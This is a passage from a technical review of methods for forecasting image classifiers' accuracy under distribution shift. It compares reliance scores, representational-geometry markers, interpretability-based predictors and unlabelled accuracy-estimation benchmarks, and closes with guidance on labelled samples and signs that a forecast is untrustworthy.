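| Corruption robustness | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Class balance | 0.76 | 0.72 | |
| Shape bias | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Object focus | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 0.35 | | −0.10 |

Object focus is a better predictor than accuracy but a worse one than class balance, which requires only ordinary labelled ImageNet images. Object focus adds almost nothing once class balance is known, since its partial correlation is then 0.07, about what chance could produce with 326 models. Corruption robustness predicts better still, and measuring it only requires distorting images the auditor already has. When corruption robustness is controlled for instead of class balance, the partial correlation for object focus is −0.09.

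These figures are probably less precise than they look, because many of the 326 models are versions of one another and so aren't independent examples. Hesse and colleagues also warn that correlations can differ between groups of models. For example, relative shifted accuracy falls as resistance to adversarial attacks rises among convolutional networks, but the two rise together among transformers.

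### Does dividing by clean accuracy distort the result?

Relative shifted accuracy, which is shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy, favours models with lower ImageNet accuracy. A model with 80% ImageNet accuracy and 40% shifted accuracy scores 0.50, while one with 74% and 39% scores 0.53, although the first is more accurate on both datasets. Using this ratio as the target therefore puts ImageNet accuracy at a disadvantage as a predictor.

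Dividing shifted accuracy by ImageNet accuracy lowers the correlations only modestly here because the models have similar ImageNet accuracy. Without the highest and lowest tenth of models, ImageNet accuracy has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, a relative spread of about 4%. Relative shifted accuracy has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a relative spread of about 26%. We can estimate the correlations with undivided shifted accuracy if we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations between logarithms. The correlation rises from 0.35 to about 0.47 for ImageNet accuracy and from 0.47 to about 0.54 for object focus. The partial correlation for ImageNet accuracy, with object focus fixed, rises from 0.02 to about 0.13. The partial correlation for object focus, with ImageNet accuracy fixed, stays at 0.34 because dividing by accuracy doesn't change how models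 with the same accuracy compare.

Accuracy on the original data is also a worse forecast of accuracy on shifted data when the models being compared have similar accuracies. Miller and colleagues found that the two accuracies closely followed a line across models that ranged from very weak to very strong. When most models lie within a few points of 80%, small deviations from the line are enough to change their ranking. An auditor choosing between several good models faces this problem, so a reliance score is most useful there.

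### What class balance measures

It seems surprising that class balance performs best, and part of its success may come from a side effect. A model that gave every class the same average confidence would get a perfect score on the confidence half of the measure, even if those confidences were badly wrong. Class balance has a correlation of 0.49 with calibration error, the difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

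The side effect matters most for vision-language models such as CLIP. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with ordinary models of the same architecture.

| | Ordinary models | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 81% | 74% |
| Relative shifted accuracy | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Calibration error | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 |

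(A relative shifted accuracy of 1.00 is possible because some of the shifted datasets have far fewer classes than ImageNet, which makes them easier.)

Class balance separates vision-language models from the rest and object focus does not, so these models probably account for some of class balance's lead. Class balance may identify them largely by their unusual confidences. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that these models' training data include pictures similar to the shifted ones, but they also find that the models beat others trained on similarly large datasets. An auditor usually knows whether a model is a vision-language model, so a measure that mainly detects this would add little to the forecast. Testing class balance within each kind of model would show how much of the 0.76 remains.

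Object focus has a similar problem. Networks pretrained without labels and then trained on ImageNet had higher object focus than ordinary networks (0.95 against 0.93), higher accuracy (84% against 81%) and higher relative shifted accuracy (0.73 against 0.58). But many of them also trained on much more data, so the partial correlation controlling for accuracy can't separate the benefit of relying less on backgrounds from the benefit of the extra training.

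Object focus is a behavioural test on edited pictures and uses no neural features. Someone has to cut out the objects, but the test needs no surrogate network or crowd workers. Its partial correlation of 0.34 shows that a measure of background reliance can add information beyond accuracy, but a spuriosity gap or RCS might do better or worse.

### Shape bias and similar measures in one architecture

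Differences in architecture and training data can produce a correlation between reliance scores and shifted accuracy even if reliance has no effect on that accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, remove both differences by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. The training methods vary: some networks were trained on heavily altered images, some adversarially, some without labels before receiving a new final layer, and one only on stylised photographs.

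Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias and two other ways in which networks differ from people. *Spectral bias* is how well a network recognises pictures that contain only coarse patterns or only fine detail. The *critical band* is the range of detail in which added noise makes the network fail. They compared these measures with accuracy on four kinds of test data: ImageNet-like photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult pictures, pictures in other styles (renditions, sketches and stylised photographs), and pictures altered by adversarial attacks.

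None of the measures forecast accuracy under all four test conditions. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its correlation with accuracy on pictures with changed style was moderate for networks without adversarial training. For adversarially trained networks, the relation was an inverted U, with the highest accuracy at a shape bias of about 0.5. The ability to use fine detail had a moderate to strong positive correlation with accuracy under every condition except adversarial attack, but the gains levelled off or reversed above a certain point. The centre of the critical band had no significant correlation with accuracy under any condition.

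ImageNet accuracy did better, averaging a rank correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks when stylised photographs and adversarial attacks are left out. Two of the remaining benchmarks closely resemble ImageNet, which inflates the average somewhat, but it is still far above the 0.35 that Hesse and colleagues found. When all the networks have the same architecture and training data, accuracy explains more of the differences between them, leaving less for another measure to explain.

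Gavrikov and Keuper warn that combining groups of networks can hide opposite trends. Several measures correlate well with accuracy among the adversarially trained networks but not among all 48 networks. The adversarially trained networks are unusually alike because they were trained with the same settings except for the type and strength of the attack.

The study does not directly test reliance on spurious features as Singla and Feizi define them. An elephant's skin texture is part of the elephant, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin is using a core feature, but it will still fail on a line drawing. A classifier that relies entirely on core features can therefore lose much of its accuracy if a shift removes the ones it uses, and neither RCS nor a spuriosity gap would reveal this.

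### Why the scores disagree about CLIP

CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS in the noise test, but CLIP does better on other tests. Vision-language models as a group have typical object focus and, relative to their ImageNet accuracy, do much better than ordinary models on pictures with changed style. CLIP also scored above the trend on images with weak spurious cues. Wang and colleagues treat this last result's agreement with earlier evidence of CLIP's robustness as support for their spuriosity rankings. By the same reasoning, CLIP's low RCS would count against the noise test, though the tests may measure different things.

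One possible explanation is that CLIP uses the surroundings heavily but has learned many more kinds of surroundings. Its training pictures come from the web, so they probably include otters in rivers, in zoos and on lawns. A photograph of an otter on a lawn would then cause CLIP no difficulty, although an ImageNet classifier might fail on it. Random noise makes every background unfamiliar, so CLIP would lose accuracy when noise covers the surroundings, and its RCS would be low. If so, CLIP's reliance on context does little harm as long as it has learned the new context. No study has tested this explanation. It also only partly fits the ordinary object focus of vision-language models, because pasted random backgrounds are real scenes but often odd ones for the object.

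The low RCS would be useful for forecasting accuracy if the new images had noisy or damaged surroundings, for example because of a faulty sensor. It would be misleading if they showed familiar objects in less common but natural places. The spuriosity gap better matches that kind of shift, although the surrogate may miss cues that only CLIP uses.

### Why adversarial training both hurts and helps

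Adversarially trained networks show the same kind of conflict. They lose more accuracy than ordinary networks when backgrounds change, but they can gain accuracy when style changes. Gavrikov and Keuper tested some of the same ResNet-50s as Moayeri and colleagues. The table includes a control network trained with the same recipe but an attack strength of zero.

| ℓ2 attack strength | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | Renditions | Sketches | Stylised photographs |
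|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 63.7% | 40.9% | 35.8% | 23.5% | 34.4% |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 61.7% | 42.0% | 38.2% | 25.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 38.9% | 24.2% | 43.9% |

With adversarial training at a strength of 0.5, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on ImageNet and also fell on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-V2. It rose by 3.1 points on renditions, 9.5 points on stylised photographs and less than 2 points on sketches. At a strength of 0.25, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet-C but fell on ImageNet. This supports the suspicion that adversarial training helps with corruptions and that this kept the ImageNet-C ratio steady.

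The likely reason is that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture but increases reliance on backgrounds. Hesse and colleagues found an average shape bias of 0.72 in 11 adversarially trained models, compared with 0.29 in ordinary ones. Stylised photographs keep an object's shape but replace its texture, so a network that depends less on texture should do better on them. Reliance on backgrounds matters when the object is in a new place.

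The gain doesn't extend to strong attacks. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, relative shifted accuracy (shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy) was 0.60 for ordinary models and 0.63 for adversarially trained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. ImageNet accuracy was 82% for the ordinary models and 74% for the adversarially trained ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough shifted accuracy of 49% and 47%, so adversarial training probably made the models label slightly fewer shifted images correctly.

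### Matching the score to the shift

Whether lower reliance goes with higher or lower accuracy can therefore depend on which cue the score measures and which cue the shift changes. If a developer had only a score for background reliance and had to choose between an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained against an ℓ2 attack of strength 0.5, the ordinary network would probably look better. It would be the better choice for photographs with new backgrounds, but the other network is several points more accurate on paintings and stylised pictures.

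| Shifted data | What changes | Score closest to the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, Waterbirds minority groups | Background | RCS, RFS or object focus |
| Images with weak spurious cues | The cues labelled as spurious | Spuriosity gap |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Background scores, but only for part of the shift |
| Renditions, stylised photographs | Mainly texture and style | Shape bias |
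| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other damage to the whole image | Corruption robustness |

Some of these matches are nearly circular. Object focus is calculated from ImageNet-9, so a good forecast of accuracy on ImageNet-9 would be weak evidence for the score. A score is more useful if it is measured on one set of images and forecasts accuracy on another. For example, networks with lower RCS on ImageNet lose more accuracy on Waterbirds.

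The 326-model correlations fit the idea that a reliance score forecasts best when it matches the shift. All five of the shifted datasets change or remove texture, and shape bias is the better forecast. With accuracy held fixed, its correlation is 0.58, compared with 0.34 for object focus. If Hesse and colleagues had used a target in which only the backgrounds changed, object focus might have been the better forecast. Their target doesn't include ObjectNet or any other set of natural photographs in new surroundings, so their results may understate how well object focus forecasts accuracy under the shifts it suits best.

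## Making a forecast and testing it on held-out results

Hesse and colleagues measured the accuracy of 326 models under distribution shift and then calculated which scores correlated with it. In a forecast, the auditor instead commits to a predicted accuracy for a new classifier before anyone tests it on shifted data.

### From a score to a frozen forecast

The auditor first names the shift and the quantity to forecast, such as accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land. "Accuracy in the real world" is too vague to check a forecast against. The reliance score should measure how much the classifier relies on the cue that this shift changes, which here is the background.

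The auditor then needs a development set, a group of classifiers whose accuracy on the named shift is already known. The baseline is the accuracy line fitted to this set, with slope a and intercept b. A second fit adds the score:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a′ × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b′ + c × score

Suppose the score is the spurious gap, and the fits give a = 0.9 and b = −0.9 for the baseline, and a′ = 0.8, b′ = −0.4 and c = −2 with the score. A new classifier has 90% in-distribution accuracy (a probit of 1.28) and a gap of 0.10. The baseline gives a forecast probit of 0.25, or 60.0% accuracy, and adding the score gives 0.43, or 66.5%. If the classifier then gets 68% on the shifted images, the error is 8 points for the baseline and 1.5 points with the score. One classifier is too little evidence to compare the two methods, so the auditor repeats this for every held-out classifier and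 reports both average errors.

Before testing the new classifiers, the auditor fixes everything that could be adjusted later, including the coefficients, the noise strength, the number of images and the sign of c. *Learning Transfers* (2026) shows why the sign matters. It predicted that, across 14 pretrained image models, a larger structural discrepancy in a model's activations would go with lower accuracy of a classifier trained on them. The association had the opposite sign, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (interval 0.05 to 0.78). Most of it came from a quantity T that affects the score, since dividing the score by T left a correlation of −0.12. If the paper had not fixed the sign in advance, the 0.47 could have been mistaken for a successful forecast.

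The baseline should be as strong as the available data allow. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores each method by how much better it predicts held-out behaviour than methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. For a classifier with labelled groups, the equivalent baseline is the average of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the shifted distribution.

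*Position* (2026) also proposes testing whether an interpretation predicts the classifier's behaviour under shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts, as it should if the mechanism is real. For a classifier that supposedly recognises birds by their shape, the auditor could forecast its accuracy on birds against a plain grey background.

The competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this protocol. Participants predict whether a language model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still solve it after a specified change, such as new numbers. They develop their methods on 150 problems, and the organisers test those methods on 30 hidden ones. In cross-validation on one model, a classifier trained on internal activations was right 58.4% of the time and one based on confidence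 signals was right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The organisers leave out cases in which the change has no clear effect, so accuracy in the competition will probably be higher than it would be on all problems.

### Effective dimension and utility

Chou and colleagues' study of representational geometry is the closest published example for image classifiers. Each image corresponds to a point in the penultimate layer's activation space, and the images of one class form a cloud. Chou and colleagues use only in-distribution images to compute markers that describe the shape of these clouds.

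*Effective dimension* is roughly how many of the directions in which a class's cloud varies matter for telling classes apart. *Effective radius* is the cloud's spread relative to the distance of its centre. *Effective utility* runs from 0 to 1. It drops when the network squeezes a class's cloud without making the classes easier to separate, and approaches 0 if every cloud collapses to a point.

The three measures determine how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. Chou and colleagues project the clouds onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time:

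critical number = (number of classes × effective dimension) / (utility × (1 + 1/radius²))

With two classes and a radius of 1, the critical number is dimension divided by utility. RegNet X 1.6GF, one of their networks, has two published sets of weights. The older set has a dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, and the newer set has a dimension of 9.19 and a utility of 0.908. If both had a radius of 1, the critical numbers would be 12.1 and 10.1, so the newer weights would separate the original classes more easily, and they do have higher ImageNet accuracy.

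Compact clouds can cause problems when the classes change, because a network that keeps only what separates its training classes may discard details that a new task requires. Chou and colleagues therefore interpret low dimension and low utility as signs of overspecialised features, which they connect to shortcut learning. They did not measure reliance on any particular spurious cue.

### Finding the relation on CIFAR-10

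Chou and colleagues trained nine network architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 to look for markers that forecast performance on new classes. For each architecture and each of two optimisers (the procedures that update a network's weights), they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starts. All the networks had at least 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

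They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on images from classes absent from the network's training data, taken from CIFAR-100 or downsized ImageNet images. The quantity to forecast was the new layer's accuracy, which varied widely even among networks with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy.

In-distribution accuracy and simple statistics, such as how many activations are zero, correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the target. Effective dimension and utility had strong positive correlations with it across architectures, optimisers and both sets of new classes.

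So did the *participation ratio*, a simpler measure of dimension:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances along each direction)² / (sum of the squared variances)

A cloud that varies equally in four directions has a ratio of 4. If one direction has variance 9 and the other three each have variance 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7. An auditor can calculate the ratio in a few lines of code, so it is a good baseline for more elaborate scores.

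### Twenty pairs of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues drew a rule from their CIFAR-10 experiments to prefer the network with the higher effective dimension and utility. They applied it to 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, so an auditor choosing by accuracy would always take v2.

The rule yields a prediction only if both markers favour the same weights by more than the sum of their standard errors. Chou and colleagues then trained new linear layers on nine other datasets, including datasets of pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, and recorded which weights did better on each.

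The markers correctly predicted the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%). Chou and colleagues compare this with 37.22% for in-distribution accuracy, but the two percentages cover different sets of comparisons. The markers gave a prediction for 14 pairs, with nine comparisons per pair. (The paper's text mentions 15 pairs, but its table lists 14.) The 37.22% matches 67 of 180, which covers all 20 pairs. The table below compares both methods on the same 14 pairs, using the published accuracies.

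| Pairs with a verdict | Markers right | ImageNet accuracy right |
|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 58 of 72 | 14 of 72 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Three vision transformers | 12 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| All 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 40 of 126 (32%) |

One comparison is a tie, and counting it in accuracy's favour would raise accuracy's total to 41 (33%). On a fair count, the markers' lead over accuracy is slightly larger than the published lead. Accuracy was correct for about half of the six pairs without a verdict.

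Some of the differences are large. For RegNet X 16GF, the v2 weights are 2.7 points more accurate than the v1 weights on ImageNet, but their accuracy on aircraft is 28.0%, compared with 41.8% for v1.

The test is still weaker evidence than 126 comparisons would suggest, because each pair of weights is used in nine of them and eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family of networks. Counting by pair, the weights chosen using the markers did better on most of the nine datasets for 12 of the 14 pairs, and the more accurate weights did so for 3.

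Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons in this set (67%). The markers' predictions differed from this simpler rule on only one pair, Wide ResNet-50, where they correctly favoured v2. The markers were still useful because nobody could have been sure in advance that v1 would usually be better, but most of their success comes from detecting one repeated difference between older and newer training recipes.

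The markers did worst on the vision transformers. For the largest, ViT-H/14, they favored v1, which was better on only one of nine datasets. The difference between v1 and v2 is also not the same for the transformers as for the other models. The v1 transformers keep their original pretrained features and have only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, while ImageNet training adjusted the whole network in v2. An auditor who had fitted the rule to convolutional networks would have had reason to distrust it on the transformers.

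Several other markers did about as well as the chosen pair. The participation ratio, some pairs of markers and a measure of neural collapse were right between 62% and 76% of the time. Some did slightly better, but choosing one of them after seeing these results would break the protocol.

### New classes and worst-group accuracy

Chou and colleagues replace the final layer for every new dataset, so their target depends on what information the penultimate layer contains. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the original final layer weights that information, so a marker that measures only the features could miss a problem in the final layer.

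The results also differ when the shift leaves the classes unchanged. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks, with their original final layers, on images damaged by noise, fog, blur and similar effects. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, although not for every kind of damage, and the link with effective dimension did not hold. A marker that predicts better than in-distribution accuracy under one shift can therefore predict worse under another.

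The advantage of the better weights can also disappear with further training. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars for 50 passes through the data, the v1 and v2 networks reached similar final accuracy, though the v1 networks sometimes learned faster at first. A forecast of which weights transfer better is most useful to someone who will train only a new final layer or has little time to fine-tune.

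### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that internal measurements of small transformers can forecast differences in behaviour that in-distribution accuracy doesn't reveal. They trained 270 networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, such as "(())", and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts.

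The shifted test used 1,000 strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network labels these strings false if it checks the nesting and true if it counts brackets. Every network had at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but on the shifted strings the networks ranged from always counting to almost always checking the nesting. Some followed neither rule and looked only at the first bracket.

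To predict which rule a network follows, Li and colleagues looked at its *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each input position gets. In "())(", the third position is a violation, because more brackets have closed than opened by then. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its weights separate violations from other positions on at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contain both.

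Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most shifted strings by nesting. The head was a reliable sign of this behaviour, but 32% of the networks that behaved this way had no such head.

Li and colleagues then tested forecasts on networks they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUC for telling nesting networks from the rest.

| Forecast based on | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen settings |
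|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone (depth, width, weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the networks were split at random, their training settings alone gave the best forecast. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay not in the fitting set, the settings were nearly useless, but the attention patterns still helped. A random split can therefore lead an auditor to underrate a score by comparing it with information that will not be available for a new kind of model. For image classifiers, this means holding out whole architectures or training recipes and including the recipe in the baseline.

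An attention pattern can also predict which rule a network follows without causing the network to follow it. Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, which removes any pattern. Networks whose heads always favour violations became worse at checking nesting, as expected. But many networks had a type of head that favours violations only when the string's last position is a violation. Removing the pattern made these networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so the pattern had been reducing the behaviour it predicted.

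In a second experiment, 79 transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary predicted whether a transformer would use sentence structure on unfamiliar sentences (AUC 0.76), but removing such heads changed the result by less than one percentage point.

A reliance score can therefore be useful for forecasting even if the feature it measures has no effect on the output. But removing that feature may not improve the classifier and could make it worse. The study shows that such forecasts are possible, but its networks are tiny and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for, so the forecasts may not work for large image classifiers.

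### Forecasting one answer at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a single model will answer a particular input correctly. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, on five tasks and ten distribution shifts. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, works only if researchers already know an intermediate step that the model computes.

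In one task, the model names the country a city is in. Huang and colleagues first use questions the model answers correctly to find the part of its activations that encodes the country. Copying this part from a question about one city into a question about another should change the answer to the first city's country. For a new question, they copy the same part into the model's processing of several known questions. If the model then gives its answer to the new question each time, it has probably computed the country properly, and they forecast that this answer is correct.

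Their test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUC under five of the shifts. The confidence column shows the best result from four ways of calculating the model's confidence, which favours that baseline. The probe column shows the better result from two probes that ignore causal roles.

| Shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
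| Price comparison with another currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Finding the unrepeated name, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, after two examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice with a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Refusing Harry Potter questions, rephrased | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. The gain is small for the last two tasks, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions without a shift, confidence was slightly better (0.81 against 0.79).

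Good in-distribution results did not guarantee that a method would work after the shift. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.96 on price comparisons in dollars but 0.63 after the currency sign changed. Internal features also helped more as the shift grew. When the examples before the city question came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74 while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

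Huang and colleagues conclude that features the model uses give the most robust forecasts, while Li and colleagues found patterns that were useful for forecasting even though the networks did not need them. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues compare many networks, so anything that develops alongside a rule can reveal it. Huang and colleagues look for individual mistakes by one model, and a mistake is more likely to show up in the activations that produce the answer.

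To forecast accuracy on a whole shifted dataset, the auditor would also have to convert the scores into probabilities and check that conversion on held-out shifts.

### Unlabelled images and confident mistakes

An auditor who has unlabelled pictures from the new setting can use other methods. *Average thresholded confidence* sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out in-distribution images above it matches the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is 90% accurate, 90% of those images exceed the threshold. If 70% of the new images exceed it, the forecast accuracy is 70%. *Neighbourhood invariance* measures how often the classifier gives the same label to altered copies of an image, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls it a promising way to forecast accuracy under shift.

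*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and true accuracy for three methods, and how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
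| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on corrupted images and on NICO++, but they failed on the worst groups of the three datasets with spurious correlations. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers are confidently wrong on these groups. A network that associates blond hair with women labels a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence forecasts high accuracy.

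Part of the failure may come from the test itself, because each worst group contains only one class and some of the ten methods assume that the mix of classes hardly changes. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the causes by running five methods that don't need several classes on single classes of PACS, where there is no strong spurious correlation. Average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, though PACS also differs from the other three datasets in the kind of shift. Their Waterbirds result comes from 30 models, with five random starts for each of six combinations of architecture and pretraining.

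A reliance score is most likely to add information where these methods fail, but it needs to pass the same test on the same models.

### Checking against a small labelled sample

An auditor who can label some shifted images should compare the forecast with a direct measurement of accuracy. If a classifier is 70% accurate on its weakest group, an estimate from 100 labelled images in that group has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

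| Labelled images from the group | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points |

The table also shows how many labelled images a forecast is worth. A forecast with a root-mean-square error of 6 points on held-out classifiers is about as informative as 58 labelled images. Labelling a sample is the better choice unless labelling is very expensive, such as when a radiologist has to do it.

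If the forecast has no consistent bias, it can be combined with the accuracy measured on a labelled sample. Each gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its squared error. With an error of 6 points for the forecast and 4.6 for the sample, the weights are 37% and 63%. If the forecast is 60% and the sample gives 70%, the combined estimate is 66.3%, with an error of about 3.6 points. Getting the same error from labelled images alone would take about 158 of them.

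Collecting the sample can take more work than labelling it. If waterbirds on land were as rare as in the Waterbirds training set, finding 100 of them by drawing at random would mean checking about 8,600 pictures. If they made up 12% of the pictures in the new setting, it would mean checking about 830. Ranking the pictures by spuriosity would find likely candidates faster, but the sample would then contain too many pictures with very weak cues, and the measured accuracy would probably be too low.

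To choose between two classifiers, the auditor should test both on the same images. Only the images that exactly one classifier gets right affect the comparison. If there are 20 of these among 100 and the classifiers are about equally accurate, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With a separate sample of 100 for each classifier, the standard error would be 6.5 points.

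### Signs that a forecast should not be trusted

- **The new classifier is unlike the ones used for fitting.** Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have very high effective dimension and generalise poorly, the reverse of the relation they found among trained networks. They limit their rule to networks with similar in-distribution accuracy.
- **A few extreme models produce the fit.** In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, R² was 0.91, but the rank correlation was only 0.48, because several very weak models stretched the line.
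- **The report gives R² without the direction.** Another method had an R² of 0.88 and a rank correlation of −0.91, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.
- **All the models share one architecture.** Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95 in such tests. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures because an auditor usually has to choose among several.
- **The forecast fails among the best candidates.** On one NICO++ test, thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.95 over all models but 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest, which are the ones a developer would choose from.
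- **Reasonable scores disagree.** The noise test and the spuriosity gap do this for CLIP.
- **The images within the groups have changed.** The old group accuracies then no longer apply, even if the reliance score is correct.
- **The labelled sample contradicts the forecast.** If 70 of 100 sampled images are correct, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. A forecast of 85% with a typical error of 3 points is then probably wrong, and averaging it with the sample would only spread the error.
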